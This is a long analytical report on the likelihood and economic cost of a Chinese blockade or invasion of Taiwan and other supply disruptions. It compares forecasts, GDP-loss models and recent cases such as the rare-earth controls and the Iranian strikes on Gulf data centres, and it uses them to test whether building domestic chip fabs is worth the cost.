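
The RAND and Metaculus figures for a blockade are hard to reconcile. RAND's question covered more kinds of attack, so its figure should have been higher, but it was about a sixth of the Metaculus figure. Forecasters might have expected the danger to come later, but few experts have suggested a rise as steep as that would require. If the chance stayed at 2% a year through 2027, it would have to jump to about 21% a year in 2028 and 2029 to reach 40% by 2030.

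The Metaculus forecast is probably the less reliable of the two. In December 2024, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a blockade at 30% before 2030 and 50% before 2035, or about 7% a year. By June 2025 they had raised those figures to 40% and 70%, and in November both the percentages and the number of forecasters were unchanged. An up-to-date forecast should fall as months pass without a blockade. At a constant risk of 12% a year, the chance of a blockade before 2030 would have fallen from 40% to about 32% by December 2026. Volunteers have little reason to return and revise their answers to a question that will not close until 2035.

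The last two rows of the table also call for caution. Good Judgment Open's *Will there be a lethal confrontation* (2025) counted any clash between the two sides' forces that killed at least two people, so a collision between coast guard ships could count even if it didn't delay chip shipments. Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* uses play money, so traders who push the price too high lose no real money.

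### Why market prices can mislead

On Polymarket, people bet real money by buying shares that pay $1 if an event happens. For unlikely events, a share can cost 3 cents even when traders think the chance is well below 3%.

Suppose everyone agrees that an invasion has a 1% chance of happening within a year. A trader who bets against it must lock up almost a dollar per share until the year ends. If the platform pays no interest and the trader could earn 4% elsewhere, a "no" share is worth buying only below about 95 cents (0.99 ÷ 1.04 = 0.952). The "yes" price can therefore stay as high as 4.8 cents, nearly five times what the agreed probability implies.

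Thin trading adds to the problem. The financial news site Value The Markets reported in *U.S. Missile Usage in Iran Raises Odds for China Invading Taiwan* that about $9,000 would have moved one Taiwan invasion contract expiring on 30 June by five percentage points. The contract traded at 2.6 cents, so one trader could have nearly tripled its price.

A forecast's usefulness also depends on how its question is worded. Struct's *Will China invade Taiwan by end of 2026?* reproduces the terms of a Polymarket contract with almost 34,000 traders. Under those terms, an offensive to take any inhabited island under Taiwan's control counts as an invasion. China could therefore trigger the payout by seizing a small island near its own coast, even if every fab on the main island kept working. A blockade without a landing would not count, though it could stop all chip exports.

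Prediction markets may also react too late to help anyone who has to build a fab, which takes years. Overton and Pan (2026), in *Why Did Polymarket Trading Surge an Hour Before the Iran War Started?*, found that bets on war with Iran spiked only an hour before the American strikes began.

### Expert surveys

Expert surveys produce the most alarming numbers. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, asks strategists each year whether China will try to take Taiwan by force within ten years. For *Global Foresight 2036*, it surveyed 447 people from 72 countries in late 2025, and 70% expected an attempt.

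That 70% is the share of respondents who agreed, which can be very different from the chance of an attack. If 70% of them put the chance over ten years at 60% and the rest put it at 10%, the average is 45%, or about 6% a year. Treating the 70% itself as the ten-year probability would give about 11% a year.

Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2033* found that 70% of respondents expected a Chinese attack on Taiwan, though only 12% of all respondents agreed strongly. TaiwanPlus' *70% of Global Security Experts Expect Chinese Attack on Taiwan by 2036* reports that the share was 50%, 65% and then 70% in the next three surveys. The recent rise therefore only returned the figure to its earlier level, and does not show a steadily growing danger. Different people answer each year, which may explain some of the movement.

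The Council on Foreign Relations asked experts about 30 possible crises in 2026. They gave 28 of them, including a crisis between China and Taiwan, at least a 50% chance. If those ratings were right, at least 14 of the 28 should happen on average. The survey may be useful for ranking dangers, but its percentages should not be used in a break-even test.

Experts rate invasion as less likely when surveys ask about it separately from lesser uses of force. In a 2022 CSIS survey of 64 China specialists, which von Sydow describes, 52% thought it likely or very likely that China would use force short of invasion within ten years, while only 8% said the same of an invasion.

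### What a quiet record can prove

Von Sydow's review also lists dated predictions. Robert O'Brien, a former US national security adviser, predicted in 2021 that an invasion could come within two years, and he repeated the prediction in 2023. General Mike Minihan wrote in a leaked 2023 memo that he had a "gut" feeling the United States would be at war with China in 2025. Both men were wrong. Von Sydow rates the reliability of the individual forecasts as fairly low because none starts from a base rate (how often such events have happened before) and no public study uses a formal statistical model.

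Cautious forecasters have a better record, but it is limited evidence of skill. Janes' *Warning intelligence report* (2025) used 11 indicators and correctly predicted intimidation rather than invasion over the following six to twelve months. Someone who always predicts peace would have done equally well. If the true chance of war is 1% a year, the chance of ten years without war is about 90%, and if it is 5% a year, the chance is still about 60%. A decade of peace is therefore only weak evidence for the lower figure.

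History suggests a rough starting estimate of 1.3% a year for the chance that China tries to invade Taiwan's main island. China made no attempt in the 77 years from 1950 to 2026, and a common rule for rare events adds one to the number of events and two to the number of years, which gives 1/79. This probably understates the present risk, because for most of that time China lacked the ships and aircraft to attempt an invasion. Still, the estimate suggests that claims of 10% or more a year need strong evidence.

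### Restrictions on minerals and older chips

Trade restrictions are common enough that their frequency can be measured. The OECD keeps an inventory of export restrictions on industrial raw materials, and in 2023 it reported that those on critical materials had grown more than fivefold between 2009 and 2020. About a tenth of world exports of these materials, by value, faced at least one restriction. However, the inventory includes taxes and licence requirements, many of which raise a buyer's costs without stopping deliveries.

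Complete cut-offs aimed at one large economy are rarer. Three stand out between 2010 and 2025:

- Japanese buyers reported in 2010 that China had stopped shipping rare earths during a territorial dispute.
- China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024 and suspended the ban about a year later.
- It blocked exports of basic chips from Nexperia's Chinese plant in October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of the company, and European carmakers ran short.

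Each of the three economies suffered one such cut-off in 16 years, a rate of about 6% a year. But the cases in the United States and Europe both came between 2023 and 2025, and counting only those years gives each a rate of one in three, about five times as high. Nobody can yet tell whether the higher rate will last. A small state that has no dispute with Beijing is probably less likely to be singled out, but it could still lose supplies that pass through a larger country's factories.

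The equivalent danger for China is close to certain, so Chinese planners deciding whether to pay extra for domestic chips have little need for a probability forecast. The United States tightened its controls on chips for China every year from 2022 to 2025. CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, expects American technology restrictions to become more systematic whichever party does well in US elections.

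### Refusal by an ally

Forecasting whether an ally will cut off access is much harder. The order that made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models in June 2026 was the first of its kind, and companies have sold such models for only about four years. With one event in four years, the standard 95% confidence interval for the yearly chance of such an order runs from 0.6% to 81%.

Cloud computing has a longer history, since American companies have sold it for about 20 years. The US government has never ordered them to cut off a whole allied country. For 20 years without a case, the rule for rare events gives a probability of 4.5% a year, but that mostly reflects how short the record is. The true figure is probably lower, because American companies would lose many of their foreign customers after such an order.

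These decisions also lie with a few people in one government, and a new president takes office in January 2029, so a base rate from one administration may be a poor guide to the next. For now, a probability for this kind of disruption is little more than a judgement about American politics. Forecasters could start a useful record by asking a precise question, such as whether the US government will order a cloud company to suspend service to any NATO government before 2029.

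### Ranges for the break-even test

Insurance prices offer some evidence of how likely damage to domestic data centres is. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite a price in the Gulf of $5 million for $100 million of coverage. If the policy lasts a year and the insurers meant to make a profit, they expected to lose at most 5% of the insured value a year. The price had risen nineteen-fold, and the same reasoning applied to the earlier price gives about 0.3%. Minor damage could be more frequent than either figure suggests.

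The ranges below are judgements based on the evidence above. In the Taiwan rows, each crisis is counted only at its most severe stage. These estimates rely less on Manifold and the Metaculus blockade forecast than on American intelligence (for 2027) and the historical record. No source gives a usable number for a quarantine, so that row is based on the assumption that China would try one more readily than a full blockade because a quarantine carries less risk of war.

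| Disruption | Chance in 2027 | Yearly chance, 2028–2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Invasion of Taiwan's main island | 0.5–3% | 1–6% |
| Full blockade without invasion | 0.5–4% | 1–10% |
| Quarantine that goes no further | 2–10% | 3–15% |
| Chinese cut-off of a critical mineral or older chips, aimed at a large Western economy or Japan | 5–30% | 5–30% |
| Ally withholds its newest AI models or chips for a time | 5–50% | 5–50% |
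| Ally orders a general cloud shutdown | 0.1–4% | 0.1–4% |
| Serious war damage to a data centre, country at peace | Below 0.3% | Below 0.3% |
| Serious war damage to a data centre, country at war | Up to 5% or more | Up to 5% or more |

Only an invasion or a blockade would stop Taiwan's chips for long. The forecasts imply a combined probability of between 1% and 7% in 2027, and between 2% and 16% a year after that. The hypothetical fabs needed a probability of 5% a year to break even, which lies inside both ranges, so the forecasts don't determine whether a project like that is worth building. A fab that breaks even at 1% a year is a reasonable purchase on almost any of these forecasts, while one that needs 20% is too expensive to justify as insurance against losing Taiwan.

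## Simulation models: how large the losses would be

Bloomberg Economics estimates that a year-long blockade of Taiwan would cost the United States 3.2% of a year's output, and that a war would cost 6.6%. A confidential industry study put the loss from missing chips alone at 11%. The break-even test depends as much on which of these figures is used as on which forecast is used.

### Chips, trade and markets

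Bloomberg Economics published its model in February 2026. It covers three sources of damage: missing chips, disrupted trade and falling financial markets.

The chip estimate starts from the loss of Taiwan's production capacity, which is 62% of the world's cutting-edge chip capacity and 31% of its less advanced capacity. Five industries use chips directly: computers and electronics, electrical equipment, machinery, motor vehicles, and other transport equipment. Together they account for 5.3% of world output, or almost $6 trillion a year. The model treats chips as a "golden screw", a part without which a production line stops, so these industries' output falls in proportion to chip supply. In a blockade, output of advanced electronics such as smartphones drops by 60%, and output of cars and other goods that use older chips drops by 30%. The model then uses input-output tables, which record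 what each industry buys from the others, to estimate knock-on losses, such as those at metal producers that sell to carmakers.

Shortages are deeper in the war scenario because China stops exporting its own older chips, while fighting and export controls cut off materials and packaging. Outside China, production falls by 75% in advanced electronics and by 65% in the other chip-using industries. Chinese factories lack only about 30% of the chips they need, because China keeps those it would have exported.

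In the war scenario, all trade between the United States and China also stops, America's allies and China impose 50% tariffs on each other, and ports in China, Japan, South Korea and South-East Asia lose capacity. In the blockade scenario, tariffs are 50% between the United States and China and 25% between China and the allies. The tariffs represent sanctions of every kind, from export bans to limits on investment.

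The model represents the shock to financial markets as a jump in the VIX, an index of how sharply investors expect American share prices to move. The jump is five standard deviations in a war, about as large as the one after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and two standard deviations in a blockade.

### First-year losses by country

| Economy | War | Blockade |
|---|---|---|
| World | 9.6% ($10.6 trillion) | 5.3% |
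| Taiwan | 40% | 12.5% |
| South Korea | 23% | – |
| Japan | 14.7% | – |
| China | 11% | 8.9% |
| European Union | 10.9% | – |
| India | 8% | – |
| United States | 6.6% | 3.2% |
| United Kingdom | 6.1% | – |

The 40% figure for Taiwan is an assumption based on other modern wars, not a result of the model. A war would cost the European Union about $2 trillion (Leonard 2026, *The EU has a US$2 trillion Taiwan problem*). Germany would lose around 14% of its output, Italy 8.8%, Spain 7% and France 6.5% (Panasyuk, *A potential war by China over Taiwan would cost the EU*). Germany's large car and machinery industries presumably explain much of the gap between Germany and the other three.

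We need the size of the economy to turn the American percentages into dollars. RSM's *American economy is a resilient beast even as job creation slows* used a round figure of $30 trillion in a comment on data for the third quarter of 2025. A year later, output in current dollars was growing at an annual rate of 6.2%, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). If the economy is now $31 trillion, which is probably slightly low, a war would cost the United States $2.0 trillion in its first year and a blockade $1.0 trillion. The $1 trillion loss in the invented example is close to this estimate for a blockade.

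The United States would bear about a fifth of the $10.6 trillion that a war would cost the world, so using the world figure in an American break-even test would overstate the value of domestic fabs about fivefold.

The table's estimates are less precise than their decimal places suggest, because changing an assumption can apparently cut a country's estimated loss by a third. The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan* reports results from an earlier version of the model, dated January 2024. America's losses hardly changed in the newer version (6.7% became 6.6%, and 3.3% became 3.2%), but China's war loss fell from 16.7% to 11%. One likely reason is that in the newer version China's export bans leave more chips for its own factories.

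### Two estimates that look only at chips

The 11% figure dates from 2022. In February of that year, just after Russia invaded Ukraine, the White House urged chip executives to study their dependence on Taiwan, and the Semiconductor Industry Association hired McKinsey to do it. Mickle reports that the consultants first asked what would happen if companies could not get chips from the island. They estimated that the United States would lose $2.5 trillion and China $2.8 trillion, or 16% of its output. In today's larger American economy, 11% is $3.4 trillion.

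That is more than three times what Bloomberg Economics expects a blockade to cost the United States, even though McKinsey considered only chips. Outsiders cannot check how McKinsey got from missing chips to lost output. A smaller concern is that the Biden administration encouraged the study while seeking subsidies for fabs, which might be a reason to distrust a high number. But the association kept the report confidential for years, so it can hardly have served as public lobbying.

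Lin Jones and colleagues estimated the effect on prices in a November 2023 working paper for the US International Trade Commission (summarised by ITIF, a Washington think tank). Taiwan makes 44.2% of the logic chips that the United States imports, and a major disruption to this trade would raise the price American manufacturers pay for logic chips by 59%. American chipmakers could increase production by 5% at most, because a new fab takes years to build.

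A 59% price rise implies a far smaller loss than the other two estimates. Suppose American manufacturers spend $100 billion a year on logic chips (an invented figure). If they kept buying the same number, they would pay $59 billion more, or about 0.2% of national output. In this kind of calculation, that is the most they could lose, because they could reduce the loss by buying fewer chips.

### Why the estimates disagree

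The models differ most in how easily manufacturers can replace a missing chip. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) explains that in an equilibrium model, where prices and production have had time to adjust, losing a cheap chip only makes a car slightly more expensive. In the short run, however, losing that chip stops production at the car factory.

The golden-screw assumption is probably closer to the truth in the first months. Companies that switch to a different chip have to change their software and recertify the product (Chatham House, *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage*, 2026), and both can take a long time. After a year or two, some companies would have finished switching, and the price model would describe them better.

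The golden screw effect could be weaker or stronger than Bloomberg Economics assumes. If manufacturers saved their remaining chips for their most valuable products, 60% fewer chips would reduce the value of production by less than 60%. But if nearly every product contained at least one irreplaceable Taiwanese chip, production could stop altogether. Bloomberg Economics calculates that the world's loss from a war would then exceed 15%. McKinsey may have assumed something closer to this extreme, which would help explain its 11% estimate.

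The size of the losses also depends heavily on inventories and on how long the disruption lasts. Bloomberg Economics assumes that chip stocks run out within weeks, while the McKinsey report found that many of the biggest American technology companies could keep operating for several months. Both scenarios last a year, mainly for simplicity, but Bloomberg Economics considers a war of a few months plausible and expects a real blockade to end in much less than a year. *If China Attacks Taiwan* (Greitens, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) includes a conflict that lasts several weeks.

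At $1.0 trillion a year, a blockade costs the United States about $83 billion a month. If it lasts three months, the fabs need two more months to restart, and manufacturers have one month of chips in stock, they are short of chips for four months and the loss is about $330 billion. With three months of stock, they are short for two months and the loss is about $170 billion. If a war destroyed Taiwan's fabs, the shortage would continue long after the first year, and the one-year figure would be too low.

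The estimates also differ in whether they count anything besides chips. *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions* (Veetil and Vemmarath, 2026) models the closure of the main East Asian sea passages, including the one between Taiwan and the Philippines. The model tracks the parts and materials that 4,350 industries worldwide buy from one another, and allows buyers and sellers to find new partners where ships can still sail. World output falls by only about 0.4%. Taiwan's chips leave by air, so the closure does not interrupt their delivery in this model.

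In the same model, closing the Strait of Hormuz costs the world about 2.8%, seven times the 0.4% loss. Chatham House, however, argues that a Taiwan crisis would do far more damage than closing Hormuz. Both can be right if most of the damage comes from losing chips, because a full blockade would also stop the aircraft that carry them. But the 0.4% understates even the shipping losses because it leaves out finished goods on their way to consumers.

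Sanctions could cost much more. *Sanctions against China in case of a Taiwan war* (Magnier) reports a forecast that full G7 sanctions would cost the world $3 trillion.

The Institute for Economics and Peace, a research group in Sydney, gave a lower estimate for a blockade. It expected world output to fall by 2.8%, or $2.7 trillion, with almost 60% of the loss in China and Taiwan, as Taipei Times (2023) reported. That would leave a loss of about $1.1 trillion for all other countries combined, roughly what Bloomberg Economics expects the United States alone to lose.

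Rhodium Group's *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict* found that a blockade would put well over $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, including $1.6 trillion of revenue at companies that use Taiwanese chips. A company's revenue is larger than its contribution to output because revenue includes the cost of parts. If a phone sells for $1,000 and its parts cost $600, the maker adds only $400 to output. Rhodium Group warns that it did not estimate lost output, and it left out sanctions, military escalation and knock-on effects, so its total could be above or below the true loss.

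### How much of the loss domestic fabs could avoid

A fab in Arizona could reduce only the losses caused by missing chips, which differ between scenarios. It would not reopen trade with China or stop a fall in share prices.

Semiconductors account for 15.5 points of South Korea's 23% war loss, or about two-thirds, according to figures in Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%*. Trade accounts for 6 points and finance for 1.5. The semiconductor share of American losses may differ, because South Korea is closer to the fighting and has a larger electronics industry for its size.

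Comparing scenarios gives a rough range for chips' share of the 3.2% loss of US output in a blockade. Bloomberg Economics attributes the world's blockade loss largely to chips, which suggests that they cause at least half of it. In the milder scenario of heightened tension, tariffs between the United States and China rise by 25% and US output falls by 0.2%. The blockade's tariffs are at least twice as high, so they would probably reduce US output by 0.4% or more. That leaves at most 2.8 of the 3.2 percentage points, or nearly nine-tenths, for chips.

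The range is wider for a war, in which output of advanced electronics falls 1.25 times as far as in a blockade and output in the other chip-using industries falls about 2.2 times as far. Applying these multiples to the blockade range gives a chip loss of 2.0% to 6.2% of American output, or 30% to 95% of the total.

Even an unlimited supply of domestic chips would not save that whole amount. For each industry, the model counts only the larger of the chip loss and the trade loss, to avoid counting the same lost output twice. If missing chips would cut a carmaker's output by 60% and lost export orders would cut it by 20%, the model records a 60% loss. Supplying all the missing chips would save 40 percentage points, because the lost orders would still cut output by 20%.

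As an invented example, suppose new American fabs could supply 10% of the advanced chips the country normally uses. In a blockade, the country would lose 60% of its usual supply, and the fabs would replace a sixth of the missing chips. In a war, it would lose 75%, and the fabs would replace about an eighth of the missing chips. The table uses the $5 billion premium from the earlier example.

| Scenario | US loss | Share caused by missing chips | Loss avoided | Break-even probability |
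|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year-long blockade, Bloomberg Economics | $1.0 trillion | 50–90% | $80–150 billion (8–15%) | 3–6% a year |
| Three-month blockade, four months of shortage | $330 billion | 50–90% | $28–50 billion (8–15%) | 10–18% a year |
| War, Bloomberg Economics | $2.0 trillion | 30–95% | $80–260 billion (4–13%) | 2–6% a year |
| Loss of Taiwan's chips, McKinsey | $3.4 trillion | All | $570 billion (17%) | 0.9% a year |

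The break-even threshold for the same fabs at the same price therefore ranges from 0.9% to 18% a year, depending on which loss estimate the government believes. That range is about as wide as the disagreement among forecasters. The McKinsey row has the lowest threshold but rests on the estimate that is hardest to check.

The loss avoided is more likely to be below these figures than above them. The table assumes that memory and packaging remain available and that all the chips stay in the United States. It also treats the whole chip loss as a shortage of advanced chips, although some of it would fall on carmakers and others that need older ones. Chips also have to be assembled into products. The Day gives Apple's reliance on Asian electronics suppliers as one reason a war would hurt the United States, so in a war there might be no factory available to put some of the phone chips made in Arizona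 into phones.

Fabs for older chips might prevent larger losses than the chips' low prices suggest. A blockade would remove about 30% of the chip supply to industries such as carmaking, so fabs that met 10% of normal demand would replace a third of the missing chips. That is twice the share that equally large leading-edge fabs would replace. Fabs for older chips would help less in a war, which would remove 65% of the supply.

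European governments cannot fully count on fabs in the United States to supply them with chips. Panasyuk reports that in one European crisis exercise, representatives of Taiwan and the United States stressed that Washington would meet its own demand first.

### What the models leave out about AI

The Bloomberg Economics model uses trade data from 2022, before most of the AI boom. The chip-using industries in the model are all manufacturers, and AI services appear only through knock-on effects. Bloomberg Economics acknowledges that a stock-market crash and a slump in AI investment could make America's loss larger than the model's estimate.

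A halt to data-centre building would reduce American output by much less than the cancelled spending, because spending on imports does not add to a country's output. AI chips are the most expensive item in an AI data centre, and Asian firms make most of them, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026). Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) reports that AI investment was a big contributor to third-quarter growth, but that its net effect was more modest because much of the money went abroad. Suppose a blockade led companies to cancel $300 billion of data centres, including $200 billion of imported equipment. American output would directly fall by $100 billion, or about 0.3%, mainly through lost work for builders and domestic suppliers.

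Falling share prices could do more harm. TSMC's ten largest customers had a combined market value of $14 trillion in early 2026. If these companies lost a third of that value and shareholders cut their annual spending by three cents for every dollar lost, spending would fall by about $140 billion a year. Domestic fabs might limit the fall in share prices if investors believed that Nvidia and Apple could keep selling some products, but a tenth of normal supply would reassure few shareholders.

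On the other hand, the AI chips already in data centres would keep working, so the immediate loss of AI services would be small. Operators could run them past their usual few years of service, though failures would slowly shrink the stock. The damage would come from lost growth in compute. If the world's stock of AI compute would otherwise have tripled, as it did in 2025, a year without new chips would leave the world with a third of the compute it had expected. How much output would be lost depends on what people would have done with the extra compute, and none of these models includes an estimate of its value.

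Military use is the hardest of the models' omissions to value in dollars. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that an invasion would set back Western AI far more than Chinese AI and could give China a decisive advantage. Estimates of lost output do not capture that danger, so a government concerned about it would have to weigh it separately.

The danger depends heavily on how long chip deliveries stop. By Epoch AI's figures, the United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022. If deliveries to America ended, China's own fabs expanded its stock by half each year, and no chips wore out, China would need about five years to catch up. A blockade of a few months would hardly change the balance, but the destruction of Taiwan's fabs could eventually reverse it. China's progress might be slower, since its chipmakers also need foreign tools. If American fabs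 could expand the US stock by 10% a year during the shortage, China would need about a year and a half longer.

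## Case reports: interruptions of chips, materials and data centres since 2021

Nobody has been able to test the simulations against a real loss of Taiwan's chips, but smaller disruptions have happened. Since 2021 carmakers have twice run short of cheap chips, China has restricted exports of rare earths, a war has cut off much of the world's helium, and Iran has attacked data centres in the Gulf. These cases provide evidence on how long a cut-off lasts and how much of the damage domestic capacity would prevent, both of which the models have to assume.

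### The car-chip shortage of 2021

The 2021 chip shortage began because carmakers misjudged demand. Car sales collapsed in the spring of 2020, so carmakers cancelled chip orders, and chipmakers gave the capacity to laptops, games consoles and other electronics that people wanted during lockdowns. Car sales recovered within months, but by then the fabs were full. Plant shutdowns made the shortage worse. A winter storm shut fabs in Texas in February 2021, a fire damaged a fab owned by the Japanese chipmaker Renesas in March, and Covid outbreaks closed packaging plants in Malaysia that summer.

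In September 2021, the consultancy AlixPartners estimated that the chip shortage would cause carmakers to build 7.7 million fewer vehicles that year and lose $210 billion in sales. That is about $27,000 per vehicle, although the missing chip often cost only a few dollars. Lost sales overstate the harm to carmakers, because scarce cars sold at higher prices. General Motors reported a record adjusted operating profit for the year. Some chips remained scarce into 2023.

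The typical buyer's stock of important chips fell from 40 days' worth in 2019 to less than five in 2021, according to a US Commerce Department survey. Toyota had asked its suppliers to hold several months' worth of chips after the 2011 earthquake in Japan. It kept its factories running longer than most, but still had to cut planned output for September 2021 by 40%. General Motors sold some cars without heated seats. Tesla rewrote its software so that its cars could use whatever chips it could buy, which Elon Musk said took a matter of weeks.

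More fabs at home would probably not have prevented the shortage. The storm and the fire both hit fabs in countries with large car industries. A domestic foundry would also have filled its order book with laptop chips in 2020, leaving no room for carmakers a few months later unless the government ordered it to serve them first. The American, German and Japanese governments asked Taiwan to arrange this priority with its own foundries. Spare capacity would have helped wherever it was, but no company was paying to keep any.

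### China's rare-earth controls

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced steep new tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. These magnets go into car motors, hard disks and some chipmaking machines. *China is Armed for an Age of Protracted Economic Warfare* (Kumar, 2026) traces the legal basis to China's Export Control Law of 2020, which allows controls to protect national security and to retaliate against other countries' controls.

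The licence rule applied to every country, and Beijing was slow to approve applications. In May, China's magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford stopped making one of its models in Chicago for a week, and Suzuki halted production of a small car in Japan. Beijing issued more licences after trade talks with Washington, and exports had recovered by August. The worst of the shortage therefore lasted two to three months.

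In October China announced much broader rules covering more elements and some foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths. Companies would have had to apply case by case for materials used to make advanced chips. After Trump met Xi Jinping at the end of the month, China suspended the October rules for a year, but the April licensing requirements stayed in force.

The United States had a large rare-earth mine in California when the controls began, but the country could refine very little of the heavier elements and made few magnets, so the mine gave carmakers little protection. Some carmakers considered sending motors to China to have the magnets fitted, which would have made them more dependent on it.

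The quick suspension may have been part of the pressure. Kumar argues that if Beijing relieves only some buyers, those buyers have less reason to keep paying for alternative suppliers, and the joint effort to develop those suppliers collapses. A short cut-off can therefore preserve the supplier's power to impose another.

### Nexperia's cheap chips

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned Dutch chipmaker, because it feared the owner would move technology and production out of Europe. Four days later China barred Nexperia's plant in Dongguan from exporting.

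Nexperia makes diodes and transistors that typically sell for a few cents. Cars contain hundreds of them, and several rivals make nearly identical parts. But a carmaker has to test a replacement before using it in a brake or an airbag, which usually takes months. When the parts ran short, Honda halted a plant in Mexico and cut production in the United States and Canada. It expected the shortage to reduce its operating profit by about ¥150 billion, or roughly $1 billion.

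China began to exempt shipments for civilian use in early November, so the full ban lasted about five weeks. Supplies remained uncertain for longer because the company's Dutch and Chinese halves were still in dispute and the Dutch side had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan.

Nexperia made most of its wafers in Europe, in Hamburg and Manchester, but sent about 70% of its products to China for packaging. Another European wafer fab would not have helped Honda or Volkswagen that autumn, but a packaging plant for these simple parts could have kept them supplied and is far cheaper to build. The Arizona fabs have the same weakness when they send AI chips to Taiwan for packaging.

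### Helium and gas through the Strait of Hormuz

Iran's war with the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026 and soon closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Iran lifted its blockade in mid-June to allow peace talks, but its Revolutionary Guards declared the strait shut again on 20 June, according to MarineLink's *Qatari LNG Carriers Re-Enter Hormuz as Traffic Through Strait Slumps* (2026). A Qatari gas tanker was attacked on 7 July, and the next shipment of Qatari liquefied natural gas (LNG) did not get through until the end of that month, according to The National's *Qatar sends first LNG shipment through Strait of Hormuz since tanker attack* (2026). Tracking data showed no Qatari gas leaving in August. Traffic picked up in September, according to MarineLink's *Qatar-Linked LNG Tankers Resume Hormuz Transits* (2026).

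The war affected chipmakers mainly through helium, which fabs use to cool wafers and which producers extract from natural gas. Pyziur and Sawoski (2026) estimate that Qatar supplied 35% of the world's helium before the war. Qatar stopped production in early March after drone attacks. Missile strikes on 18 March then removed 17% of its LNG capacity, possibly for up to five years, according to the Qatar Financial Centre's *Helium under pressure*. In November, Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) reported that about 30% of the world's helium supply had been cut off since the war began.

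Taiwan was vulnerable because it depended heavily on Qatar. Hsiao (2026) calculated in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* that Taiwan bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier. On 10 July, China temporarily banned helium exports to protect its own users, which worsened the shortage for everyone else (Hsiao, 2026, *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears*).

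Buyers adapted by changing suppliers. By mid-July the United States had become the largest source of helium and other noble gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to customs data (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). Once purified, American helium works as well as Qatari helium, so fabs did not have to redesign anything.

Chipmakers could also outbid other users. According to Pyziur and Sawoski, makers of chips, flat screens and optical fibre use 17% of the world's helium. After the loss of Qatar's 35%, the remaining supply was still almost four times what these industries needed. Other buyers, including hospitals that use helium to cool MRI scanners, may have borne more of the shortage.

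The disruption to gas supplies was a more direct danger to Taiwan. The island got about a third of its LNG from Qatar, generates nearly half its electricity from gas and stores less than two weeks' supply. In *Crisis in the Strait of Hormuz*, written in April for the French think tank IFRI, Simorre (2026) found that Taiwan's state energy companies were bearing much of the extra cost. Simorre expected Taiwan to burn more coal for a while, buy more American gas and return to nuclear power.

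There is little sign that any of this reduced chip output. QFC had warned that the helium shortage could seriously constrain chipmakers if it lasted through the summer. It did, but TSMC took its record share of foundry revenue in the second quarter and in October still expected fast growth for the year. Rising prices could hide a small loss of production in those figures, but are unlikely to hide a large one. In July, Taiwan's economy ministry also called the chip supply chain resilient, after former Intel chief Pat Gelsinger warned about the island's energy supply (Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026)). The ministry has an interest in reassuring customers, so TSMC's sales are better evidence.

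American fabs had a domestic supply of helium because the United States is a major producer. This advantage mattered less than expected because Taiwan could also buy American helium. It would matter much more if the United States followed China's example and banned exports. St. John (2026) reported in *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* that the US government added helium to its list of critical materials in October because it is used in chipmaking.

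### The attacks on Gulf data centres

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Debris from another strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. The Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

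AWS divides each of its regions into at least three zones with separate buildings and power, so that if one fails, the others can take over. But the zones lie within 100 kilometres of each other, which puts them all within reach of the same attack (Chan 2026, *Iran's revenge*). The drones knocked two of the three Emirati zones offline. The sites suffered structural damage and lost power, and at some of them the water used to put out fires caused further damage.

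Customers of two large banks, several payment companies and the taxi and delivery app Careem lost service, according to Digital Today. How long each outage lasted depended on whether the company had a copy of its systems elsewhere. The news publisher EnterpriseAM was offline for more than a day and then switched to a backup in another country.

Repairing the buildings took far longer. At the end of April, Amazon still expected the work to last several months and had suspended billing in the region (Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026)). On 15 September it announced that it could not restore anything stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirati zones, so customers without a backup elsewhere lost their data. Amazon said most customers had by then restarted in other regions from backups or from data they could still copy (Haranas'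 *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026)).

In March AWS reported damage to one site in Bahrain. By September it reported damage to several zones there, more than its backup design could withstand (InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026)). Later attacks may explain the difference. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had struck Amazon in Bahrain and Oracle in Dubai in April (bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026)), and Amazon in Bahrain again in July. AWS did not confirm the July strike on its public status page at the time, according to W.Media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026).

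The Emirati central bank requires banks to store customer data and backups inside the country, which made the damage worse. Within ten days of the attack, the central bank was issuing short-term permits to move some data abroad (Semafor, *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes*, 2026). Abdul Aziz Al Ghurair, who chairs the country's banking federation, told The National (2026) that moving was neither quick nor cheap, because a bank first needs a contract, a site and servers in the other country. A bank that had been allowed to arrange these before the attack could have switched much sooner.

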